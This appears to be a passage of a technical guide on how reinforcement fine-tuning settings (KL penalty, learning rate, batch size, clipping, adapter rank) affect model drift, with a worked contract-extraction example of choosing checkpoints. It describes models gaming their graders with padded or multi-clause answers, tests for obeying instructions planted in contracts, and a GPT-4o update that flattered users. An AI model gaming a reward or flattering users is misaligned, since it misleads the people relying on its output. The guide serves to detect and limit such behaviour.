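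DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 to 50%, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. This doesn't show how much dropping the KL penalty helped, because the published comparison attributes the gain to five other changes and doesn't list this one. Shah and colleagues tested the penalty more directly and found higher mathematics scores with a smaller β in both of their stable set-ups.

Later recipes differ in how they use the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, followed DAPO in removing it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* treats the penalty's strength as a setting to choose for each field, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

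*Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the KL penalty throughout a long training run but replaced the reference model whenever the KL divergence suddenly rose or scores on programming problems dropped. The researchers also cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier steps each time. The model could then continue to improve.

Each such reset permits more drift from the original model. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds that each reach the optimum produce the same model as one round with β divided by k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore take the 1% exploit to 36%, as one round at β = 0.1 does. In experiments, the reward roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was higher with resets than in a single round. The researchers think this difference came from the path of training, which the formula for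 the optimum ignores.

These recipes depend on the reward being right. A customer whose grading program checks everything that matters can reasonably start with little or no KL penalty. When the grader is a language model, large changes to the model being trained are more likely to include exploits, and the success of a mathematics recipe is weak evidence about that risk.

### Setting a penalty or choosing a checkpoint

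| | KL penalty | Choosing a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| When the customer decides | Before the run | During or after the run |
| Effect on training | Changes every update | None, unless the customer also ends the run |
| What the customer needs | A β that suits the grader and the task | Saved checkpoints and a good held-out score |
| Cost of changing one's mind | Another run | More scoring |

A KL penalty can make the exact stopping time matter less. In Gao and colleagues' runs with strong penalties, drift levelled off, so the later checkpoints were all about equally far from the starting model. That would help a customer who can't watch the run, or whose service keeps only late checkpoints, but only if the run levels off near the point of best quality. No formula gives the right penalty weight, β, in advance, and the run will stop short of that point if β is too large or pass it if β is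 too small.

The customer needs an independent score to find out which has happened, and that same score would have identified a good checkpoint. Trying four values of β also costs $8,000, at $2,000 for each 80-step run. A single run with eight saved checkpoints provides eight levels of drift for $2,000, plus the cost of scoring them.

If the customer runs all four and compares eight checkpoints from each, selection bias also grows, because there are 32 candidates instead of eight.

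## Which other training settings limit drift, and which can a customer change?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Bedrock don't let RFT customers set a KL penalty, but customers can still influence drift through settings that determine how large the updates are, how many there are and how consistently they push in the same direction.

### Learning rate and number of steps as a budget

The learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights, and the number of steps controls how many changes there are. The number of steps follows from three other settings:

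steps = epochs × training examples / prompts per batch

With 1,000 examples, batches of 128 and six epochs, a run has about 47 steps. If the learning rate is constant, multiplying it by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far the model can drift.

How drift grows with this budget depends on whether the updates agree. While the model is still close to its starting point, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. If every step pushes in the same direction, the distance grows in proportion to the steps. If the directions are random, many pushes cancel out, and the distance grows only with the square root of the steps. Compared with an ordinary run, this gives:

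| Change to the run | KL divergence if all steps agree | KL divergence if directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the steps | 4 times | 2 times |
| Twice the learning rate | 4 times | 4 times |
| Twice the steps at half the rate | Unchanged | Half |

Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty resembled the middle column. In such a run, if a customer halves the learning rate, the drift previously reached at step 40 should occur at about step 80. The longer run costs more, but checkpoints saved at the same interval are half as far apart in drift, so one is more likely to fall near the peak.

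The budget is an unreliable guide to drift in at least three situations. First, too high a learning rate makes training unstable, and a shorter run doesn't fix that. According to Fireworks AI's *Parameter Tuning* (June 2026), the reward rises briefly and then collapses. Second, drift can slow while the budget keeps growing, because GRPO gets no signal from groups of answers with equal scores. Third, many runs lower the learning rate during training. If it falls steadily to zero, the run has half the budget of an equally long run at a constant rate. Step 50 of a 100-step run then differs from the end of a 50-step run, so a customer can't reproduce a good early checkpoint just by planning a shorter run.

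AWS tested learning rates across seven orders of magnitude on Qwen3-1.7B, using 1,000 school mathematics problems and one epoch of about 16 steps. With LoRA, the best validation reward came at rates between 1e-4 and 1e-3, about ten times the best rate for full training. AWS found LoRA less sensitive to the learning rate, but training with either method could collapse at rates outside its best range. AWS did not measure how far the models drifted.

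AWS came closer to testing the budget with supervised fine-tuning. In *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge*, a June 2026 post, it reports runs with the Nova 2 Lite model on a medical reasoning dataset:

| Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| 5e-6 | 312 | 0.0016 | 63.3% |
| 1e-5 | 312 | 0.0031 | 63.5% |
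| 1e-5 | 624 | 0.0062 | 61.4% |

Halving the learning rate made almost no difference to performance on the task or on three general benchmarks. Doubling the epochs lowered accuracy on the task and, according to AWS, general performance. These seem to be single runs with no grader for the model to exploit, and AWS's post doesn't give the general scores.

A learning rate that works on one service may be far too high or too low on another. AWS has published rates of 1e-7, 1e-6, 4e-5 and 1e-4 for different RFT products. Part of this range comes from settings that multiply the rate. The sample recipe in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* (July 2026) sets a rate of 1e-6 but multiplies it by 64 for part of the adapter, making the rate there 6.4e-5.

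### Batch size and answers per prompt

With a larger batch, each epoch has fewer steps, and updates point in a steadier direction because each one averages over more prompts. With 1,000 examples, reducing the batch from 128 prompts to 32 increases the steps per epoch from about 8 to about 31. If the customer keeps the same learning rate and number of epochs, the KL divergence could be 4 to 16 times as large. To compare two batch sizes fairly, a customer should therefore use checkpoints with similar drift, not checkpoints from the same epoch.

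It also matters whether the batch size counts prompts or answers. For Nova models, a batch size of 256 with 8 answers per prompt means 256 prompts and 2,048 answers in an ordinary SageMaker training job. On SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's service for large training clusters, the same setting means 32 prompts and 256 answers.

Sampling more answers per prompt makes it more likely that a group contains both good and bad ones. If the model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, results are mixed in 34% of groups of 4, 57% of groups of 8, and 81% of groups of 16. More of the prompts then contribute to each update, which can speed up drift as well as learning.

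Larger groups also strengthen GRPO's response to rare answers, whether they are exploits or improvements. If one answer in a group of n beats n − 1 tied answers, its standardized advantage is √(n − 1), which is 1.7 in a group of 4 and 3.9 in a group of 16. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402* (November 2026 version), part of the documentation for the company's Tinker training service, deliberately leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Without it, going from a group of 4 to a group of 16 raises the winning answer's advantage only from 0.75 to 0.94 times the difference in reward.

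However, small groups won't keep a common exploit out of training. With 128 prompts and 8 answers to each, the model writes 1,024 answers per step, so an exploit found in 1% of them appears about ten times per step.

OpenAI and Microsoft customers control the number of answers per example indirectly, through a setting called the compute multiplier. In 2025, Microsoft gave its range as 0.5 to 3 and said that a higher value produces more answers. In April 2026, Microsoft wrote that it expected this setting and the number of epochs to affect quality most, and advised customers to change one at a time.

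### Clipping

Clipping compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of the two, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% doesn't improve the training objective any further. Changes aimed at other tokens can still push the probability past that limit.

Clipping limits how fast a model drifts but not how far, because the comparison restarts with each new set of answers. Suppose an exploit consists of a single token with a probability of 1%, and clipping lets that probability grow by at most 20% per round. The probability can then reach 38% after 20 rounds. With an upper limit of 1.28, which allows 28% growth per round and which Fireworks AI used for its version of DAPO, it can reach 38% in 15 rounds.

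The limits aren't comparable between algorithms. Fireworks AI also offered GSPO, which applies limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 to the average change per token over a whole answer. These limits allow more change than they appear to, because small changes compound across tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, an average ratio of 1.0004 makes the complete answer 49% more likely.

Clipping has almost no effect when training makes only one update per set of answers, because the model hasn't changed since it wrote them and every ratio is about 1. It matters more when an earlier version of the model wrote the answers. SageMaker's service for tasks with several turns allows answers to be up to three steps old by default, according to AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* (August 2026). AWS recommends ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2 for a first run. It warns that collapses tend to appear between steps 40 and 80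 with CISPO, an algorithm that starts with an upper limit of 6.

### Adapter rank and weight decay

The weights that LoRA adds are a scaled product of two thin matrices, A and B:

new weights = original weights + (alpha / rank) × B × A

The rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and alpha is a scaling factor. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix.

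A low rank is poor protection against a faulty grader, because it restricts the model to fewer kinds of change but each change can still be large. In AWS's learning-rate experiment, even rank-1 adapters came within about 5.5% of the best validation reward from full training. If an adapter this small can learn to solve mathematics problems better, it can probably also learn to recite a security policy.

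Changing the rank can affect drift unexpectedly, because the effective learning rate is proportional to alpha divided by rank. AWS's defaults for multi-turn tasks are a learning rate of 4e-5, a rank of 32 and an alpha of 64, which give an effective learning rate of 8e-5. Raising only the rank to 64 halves the effective learning rate. To add capacity without changing it, AWS recommends doubling both rank and alpha.

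AWS's supervised experiments with images and text suggest that the ratio of alpha to rank affects forgetting. With rank and alpha both set to 64, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 68.5%. With a rank of 32 and an alpha of 128, a ratio four times as high, it rose to 65.8%, and AWS reports that the model lost noticeably more general ability. Both settings changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

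Weight decay shrinks the trained weights a little at every step. With LoRA, this pulls the model back toward its starting point, but in short runs the pull is far too weak to replace a KL penalty. The multi-turn service multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so even the maximum setting of 1 shrinks the adapter by only 0.4% over 100 steps at the default learning rate.

### Reasoning effort

Higher reasoning effort usually makes the model write more before it answers, so the same drift per token adds up to more drift per answer. The training answers in OpenAI's sample log averaged 3,330 reasoning tokens. If drift were 0.001 nats per token, an answer of that length would drift 3.3 nats, and one a third as long would drift 1.1. Lower effort may still not protect quality, because the drift per token may change too.

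If the reasoning effort changes between training and deployment, the customer also tests different behaviour from what they deploy. AWS advises customers to match the reasoning settings, and the same advice applies when comparing checkpoints.

### What the services let customers change

The table leaves out evaluation settings. "Answers" means answers per prompt.

| Service and date of the rules | Main settings, with defaults or ranges | KL coefficient |
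|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier, compute multiplier, reasoning effort | None |
| Microsoft Foundry, June 2026 | The same kinds of settings; reasoning effort is medium by default, and the service chooses most other values | None |
| Amazon Bedrock, June 2026 | Epochs 1–50, batch 16–512, learning rate 1e-7 to 1e-3, answers 2–16, reasoning effort | None |
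| SageMaker serverless, August 2026 | Epochs 1–100, batch 128–1,024, learning rate 1e-7 to 1e-3, answers 1–32, clipping, rank 8–128 | 0 to 0.1; no default given |
| SageMaker multi-turn, August 2026 | Defaults: 1 epoch, at most 50 steps, batch 128, learning rate 4e-5, 8 answers, rank 32 | None listed |
| SageMaker with Nova, December 2025 | Recommended: 1 epoch, batch 256, learning rate 1e-7, 8 answers, rank 32 | Not mentioned |
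| SageMaker with Nova, July 2026 | Sample recipe: batch 32, learning rate 1e-6, 4 answers, clipping 0.2 | 0 in the sample recipe |
| Fireworks AI's former managed RFT, June and October 2026 | Defaults: 1 epoch, learning rate 1e-4, 8 answers, rank 8 | 0.001 for GRPO; none for DAPO and GSPO |
| Tinker, November 2026 | Learning rate 1e-6 to 1e-4, 4 answers by default | 0 by default |

OpenAI's Ruby library lists seven RFT settings: the five in the table, the evaluation interval and the number of evaluation samples. None of them is a penalty coefficient, though OpenAI offers one for DPO, a separate method. Microsoft adds the same evaluation settings, compute multiplier and reasoning effort to its ordinary fine-tuning settings. On Bedrock, AWS also lets customers limit the length of prompts and answers, but it fixes the adapter rank at 32.

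A service that has no setting for the KL penalty may still apply a fixed one that customers can't see or change.

Customers who can set a KL coefficient should check whether its value is high enough to limit drift. AWS's *RFT* gives a maximum of 0.1 for SageMaker's serverless service. In the earlier two-answer example, a penalty of 0.1 still let an exploit grow from 1% to 36% of answers, so the maximum may not be enough to contain an exploit that raises the reward. For Nova, AWS's June post describes a continuous KL penalty in SageMaker training jobs, but the July recipe sets the coefficient to zero, so a customer who copies that recipe has to add the penalty.

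On Fireworks AI's former service, entering 0 selected the chosen algorithm's default penalty, which was 0.001 for GRPO, rather than removing the penalty. The command reference, Fireworks AI's *firectl reinforcement-fine-tuning-job create*, still listed this override in October 2026. On Tinker, the default of 0 means no penalty, although Thinking Machines Lab suggests starting at 0.05.

### Estimating drift from outside

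Without a KL coefficient, the learning rate and the number of steps control drift most directly, and the easiest way to reduce drift is to use an earlier checkpoint. Another run with a lower learning rate is worthwhile if the reward is unstable, or if quality peaks between two checkpoints that are too far apart.

Customers who write their own training code can measure drift directly by tracking the model's divergence from the starting model. A sudden jump in this figure may indicate reward hacking. Fireworks AI distinguishes it from the divergence between the model and its previous version, which normally stays near zero. Fireworks AI's ready-made code doesn't always record divergence from the starting model, so customers may have to add it.

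Customers of closed services can estimate part of the drift by asking the starting model and a checkpoint the same questions many times. Suppose the starting model answers a security question with "yes" 25 times and "needs review" 25 times, and the checkpoint answers "yes" 45 times and "needs review" 5 times. The estimated divergence between the labels is 0.37 nats. The true divergence between complete answers is at least as large as the true divergence between labels, because the explanations may have changed too.

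This estimate is noisy. With 50 answers from each model and three possible labels, two identical models would show a divergence of about 0.04 nats by chance. A label that the starting model never used would make the estimate infinite, so the customer should add a small number, such as 0.5, to every count. Averaging over several questions makes the estimate less noisy.

Training logs give weaker evidence of drift. Bedrock reports the average answer length and the policy entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. AWS treats a sharp fall in entropy to near zero as a sign that the model has collapsed into repeating one response. A change in length is harder to interpret. In AWS's example run on school mathematics, answers shrank from about 625 tokens to 400 while the validation reward improved, so the model had changed, apparently for the better.

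Scores on unrelated tasks show whether drift has damaged something the customer needs. The company with the security questionnaire could have the starting model and each checkpoint write the same 100 client e-mails, then compare the results in pairs. A clear drop is a good reason to choose an earlier checkpoint. Stable scores are less informative, because the model may have changed a lot on security questions without getting worse at e-mails.

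## What does a careful choice look like from start to finish?

Suppose a company that reviews supplier contracts wants a model to extract terms from them. The company and its figures are fictional, but the task is realistic, since OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists extracting excerpts for legal claims. A typical prompt contains a contract and a question about how much notice the buyer must give to end it. The model should return the term, such as "90 days", and the sentence that states it. A grading model compares the response with a reference answer and scores it between 0 and 1.

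Besides its training examples, the company has 300 validation prompts, 150 prompts for an independent score, and 300 test prompts that no model has answered yet. Lawyers have written down the correct terms for the last two sets, and they mark each answer right or wrong without knowing which checkpoint produced it.

The run has 160 steps and eight checkpoints:

| Step | Training reward | Validation reward | Right according to the lawyers (of 150) | Planted instructions obeyed (of 100) | Unrelated tasks done acceptably (of 100) | Tokens per answer |
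|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.52 | 93 | 1 | 95 | 420 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 99 | 1 | 95 | 450 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 109 | 0 | 94 | 520 |
| 60 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 116 | 1 | 95 | 640 |
| 80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 119 | 1 | 93 | 810 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 117 | 2 | 93 | 990 |
| 120 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 110 | 1 | 91 | 1,250 |
| 140 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 103 | 2 | 92 | 1,600 |
| 160 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 97 | 5 | 88 | 2,050 |

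A planted instruction is a sentence in a contract that tells the model to report a false term. The unrelated tasks are summaries and e-mails that the company also wants the model to write.

Both rewards keep rising until the end of training, but the lawyers' score peaks at step 80. After that, the model quotes several neighbouring clauses at once more and more often. The grading model gives full marks if the right notice period is somewhere in the answer, but a lawyer can't use an answer with three different periods in it.

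### Rules written before training

The company wrote down four rules before it started the run:

1. The lawyers' score decides between checkpoints. The rewards serve only to monitor the run.
2. A checkpoint may obey at most 3 of the 100 planted instructions, must do at least 90 of the 100 unrelated tasks acceptably, and may use at most 1,500 tokens per answer on average.
3. Among the checkpoints that pass, the company takes the earliest one within one standard error of the best, because it has probably drifted least.
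4. That checkpoint must beat the starting model by at least two standard errors on the same 150 prompts. It must then get at least 70% of the test prompts right and again clearly beat the starting model.

Someone who has already seen the table can justify almost any choice. For example, a 600-token limit would leave only the checkpoints from steps 20 and 40.

Researchers sometimes fix such a rule in advance too. In *InfoMem* (2026), which trains models to work with long documents, every reinforcement learning run had 120 steps, with an evaluation every two steps. The researchers took the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and, in a tie, the earlier one. This rule keeps them from choosing by test results, but the tiebreak applies only when scores are exactly equal. With up to 60 candidates, the winner may be ahead by a single lucky answer, which is why the company treats small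 differences as ties.

The company also measured the starting model before training. Microsoft recommends doing this with 10 to 100 examples and trying to improve the system prompt first. Otherwise, the customer may credit training with a gain that better instructions would have produced without it. The starting model in the table already uses the best prompt the company found.

### Saving the checkpoints

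If the service keeps only the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, as OpenAI's does, the company will be left with steps 120, 140 and 160, all after the peak. The company therefore pauses the job every 20 steps to get a snapshot.

Without the pauses, the best remaining choice would have been step 120, with 110 right answers. That is still 17 more than the starting model got, so the company might never have noticed that it had lost a better checkpoint.

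### Applying the minimum scores

Step 140 exceeds the token limit, and step 160 fails all three requirements. The other six checkpoints pass.

With these minimum requirements, a large gain in extraction can't make up for a model's obeying planted instructions, as it could if the company combined all the measures into a weighted average. The requirements also save work, because the lawyers could have skipped the 150 answers from step 140.

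The token limit is there because training can make answers much more expensive. In OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example on medical questions, training raised the average number of reasoning tokens per answer from 424 to 1,820 and the score by about 5 points. Microsoft likewise tells users, in its instructions for coding agents, to measure token cost alongside accuracy.

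Small test sets make the minimums unreliable near the limit. A model that obeys 5% of planted instructions has a 26% chance of passing by obeying no more than 3 of 100, and one that obeys 2% has a 14% chance of failing. If a violation would be serious, the company should test its final choice on several hundred more of these contracts before deploying it.

### A checkpoint that passes

Step 80 has the most right answers, so the company compares the earlier checkpoints with it, question by question. It then compares its choice with the starting model and the last checkpoint:

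| Comparison | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 80 and step 40 | 16 | 6 | 6.7 points | 2.2 |
| Step 80 and step 60 | 9 | 6 | 2.0 points | 0.8 |
| Step 60 and starting model | 31 | 8 | 15.3 points | 3.9 |
| Step 60 and step 160 | 28 | 9 | 12.7 points | 3.2 |

Step 60 is within one standard error of the best, step 40 isn't, and step 20 is further behind. So the company chooses step 60, which also uses about a fifth fewer tokens than step 80.

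If the company had treated two checkpoints as tied unless they differed by 2.58 standard errors (the Bonferroni threshold for five comparisons), it would have chosen step 40 and probably lost several points of accuracy. With only 150 prompts, failing to prove a difference is weak evidence that two checkpoints are equally good.

Step 160 is no longer eligible because it failed the minimums. Comparing it with step 60 is still useful because many customers would have deployed the last checkpoint without looking further. If step 160 had been clearly better, the company would have had to ask whether its token limit was worth the loss in accuracy.

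Finally, the company runs step 60 and the starting model on the 300 test prompts, as AWS also recommends. The lawyers mark 225 of step 60's answers (75%) and 189 of the starting model's (63%) as right. Step 60 alone is right on 56 prompts and the starting model alone on 20, so the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 6.5 to 17.5 percentage points. Step 60 meets the last rule, so the company deploys it. The company should report the 75% accuracy from this test rather than the 77% from the prompts it used to choose the checkpoint.

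### When the differences are too small

Suppose the run had gone less well. The starting model gets 103 of the 150 prompts right, step 20 gets 108, and the best checkpoint, step 80, gets 112. If step 80 alone is right on 13 prompts and step 20 alone on 9, their scores are within one standard error of each other, so the company's third rule selects step 20.

Neither step 20 nor step 80 is clearly better than the starting model. Step 20 leads by only five answers, which is 0.9 standard errors if it alone is right on 18 prompts and the starting model alone is right on 13. Step 80 leads by only 1.4 standard errors if the counts are 25 and 16, and luck probably inflated that lead because step 80 scored highest of several candidates. If all the checkpoints were clearly better than the starting model, the company could deploy step 20 without knowing which one was best.

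The company can keep the starting model or have the lawyers label more prompts. If step 80's true lead were 6 points and the models continued to disagree as often, the company would need about 590 prompts, about 440 of them new, to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. It would need more if the true lead is smaller, which is likely because step 80 was picked for its high score.

It shouldn't use the 300 test prompts to break the tie, because it still needs them for the final measurement. It also has to decide whether 6 points would justify the hosting fee and the extra tokens. If they wouldn't, it has no reason to pay for more labels.

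### When no checkpoint beats the starting model

In the worst case, the starting model gets 116 prompts right and the best checkpoint gets 114. This can happen on a real service. In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, Jesson tested OpenAI's service for TensorZero, which makes tools for language-model applications. RFT made o4-mini worse at a customer-service task, and supervised fine-tuning of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave better results than RFT.

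The company could repeat the run and save a checkpoint every 4 steps instead of every 20, which would give it 40 candidates. But if quality changes gradually, a checkpoint from step 68 will be about as good as those from steps 60 and 80, and both of those are worse than the starting model. The lawyers would also need about 50 hours to mark 6,000 answers, at half a minute each.

Comparing more checkpoints also makes a false success more likely. Suppose all the checkpoints are only as good as the starting model. If the comparisons were independent, at least one of 8 checkpoints would appear better by two standard errors about 17% of the time, and at least one of 40 about 60% of the time. The real chances are lower because the comparisons share the same starting model, but they still grow with the number of checkpoints.

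All the checkpoints in a run are trained on the same reward. If the grader has overrated long quotations since the first step, an earlier checkpoint will also quote at too much length, though to a smaller degree. Training again with a better grader changes what the model learns, so it can produce models that the first run never would have.

The failed run is useful for this repair. The lawyers have marked 150 answers from each of nine models, or 1,350 in all, including many that exploit the grader. The company can

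- read the answers that the grader scored highly and the lawyers marked wrong
- rewrite the grading instructions, for example to give no credit if an answer contains more than one notice period
- have the new grader score all 1,350 answers again.

If the new grader still gives step 160 a higher average than the starting model, the grader isn't ready. This check costs only the grading calls, while another 160-step run at $25 per step costs $4,000. The company would do better to set aside the answers to some prompts during the repair and check the new grader on those, since it could otherwise fit the grader's instructions too closely to the examples it has read. Even a grader that passes may have faults that appear only when a new model is trained against it.

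Some advice conflicts with using a separate score to find such faults. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a repost of instructions for AI agents that fine-tune models on Microsoft's platform, recommends grading training and evaluation the same way. It cites an experiment in which a program graded the training answers, a language model graded the evaluation answers, and the gap between training and validation was more than 0.24. If the evaluation grader is closer to what the customer wants, the gap reveals a real problem, and evaluating with the training grader would hide it. Training with the better grader could solve the problem, but the customer would then need another independent score.

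The next round needs new examples for the independent score, because the lawyers' marks on the 150 prompts have shaped the grader. The company can still use the 300 test prompts if it stopped before running them. If a checkpoint had instead passed every earlier rule and failed only on the test, the company would need new test prompts too, because it would have decided to retrain based on the old ones and would probably have read the wrong answers to find out why.

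### Documented cases

We found no public account from 2025 or 2026 of a customer deploying an earlier RFT checkpoint after a later one got worse. Companies may make such choices without publishing them. The closest cases involve a repaired grader, a test before each deployment, and the withdrawal of a finished model.

In the medical example in its guide, OpenAI trained o4-mini on 100 questions whose answers should be a single phrase. The first grader compared wording, and the reward hardly rose. OpenAI then switched to a GPT-4.1 grader that followed a rubric. o4-mini added synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans to its answers, and scores sometimes rose by 20 to 30 points without an improvement in clinical accuracy. OpenAI used some of these padded answers to design a tighter rubric and trained again. The guide doesn't mention going back to an earlier checkpoint.

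The new grader gave the trained model an average score of 0.72 and the starting model 0.67 over three sets of answers to 100 held-out prompts. However, the same grader had supplied the reward, and the service had already used the 100 prompts for validation during the run. According to OpenAI, the score from the original wording-based grader didn't improve much. A company following the contract example would have wanted experts to mark answers to new prompts before deploying the model.

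Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, keeps training its Composer model with reinforcement learning while people use it, and releases a new checkpoint only if the evaluation results are good. One cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests with real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These figures measure the improvement in the released model, not how often the evaluation stopped a bad checkpoint.

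The best-known withdrawn release is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had generally looked good and that a small group of users seemed to like the model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI rolled the update back after three days. Some OpenAI experts had raised concerns about the model's style before the release, but the company had no specific test for excessive agreeableness, and therefore no minimum score that the model had to meet.
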